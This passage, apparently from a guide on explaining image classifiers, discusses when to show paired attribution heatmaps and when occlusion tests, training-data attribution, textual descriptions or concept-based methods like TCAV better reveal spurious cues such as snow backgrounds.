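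### When to show two maps together

Showing two maps is useful if each helps with a different part of the viewer's question. A viewer deciding between "wolf" and "husky" could see a map for each class, made with the same method and colour scale. Another useful pair shows the same animal on snow and on grass, so the viewer can see whether the marked area moves.

Showing maps from two different methods for the same class is riskier. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two maps disagree, most viewers cannot tell which one to believe and may pick the one that fits their expectations. The radiologist interviewed by Boggust and colleagues worried that comparing several maps would take too long in a clinic. A team that wants to show a pair of maps should test the pair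 with a separate group in the task study.

### When another form of explanation fits better

If someone already suspects a particular cue, changing the photographs is a more direct test than looking at a map. The spurious score does this for a planted cue. For vision transformers, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) removes one piece of the image at a time and checks whether the important pieces lie outside the object. In some ImageNet classes, predictions for many images depended strongly on such pieces, including watermarks and backgrounds.

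Some cues are hard for a heatmap to show. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to rely on a blurred background, and none of the attribution methods they tested revealed it reliably. In other cases, the cue isn't in the photograph being explained. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to associate a red patch with sheep and then labelled a sheep without the patch "cow". Grad-CAM couldn't mark the missing patch, but tracing the error to the pixels that mattered in the most influential training photograph revealed it.

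When viewers can see where the evidence is but not what it is, words or examples may help. *UNBOX* (2026) produces written descriptions of what a classifier responds to, using only its output probabilities. The descriptions for "daisy" showed that one classifier focused on the vegetation behind the flower. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) covers models that base their answers on a list of visual or verbal concepts. Users mark the irrelevant concepts, such as snow for wolves, so that the model can learn not to rely on them.

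Some evidence suggests that concepts work better than heatmaps for helping people spot a classifier that relies on a false cue. In Adebayo and colleagues' user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible false cues. For a classifier that relied on such a cue, the median rating among people who were warned was 4 with no explanation, 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps and 2 with TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies. Without a warning, the median was 3 with either method, so people didn't clearly reject the classifier.

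TCAV can only test concepts that users have already thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal cues that nobody suspected. Until a task study confirms this for a team's own viewers, it is safer to list the likely cues and test each one directly.
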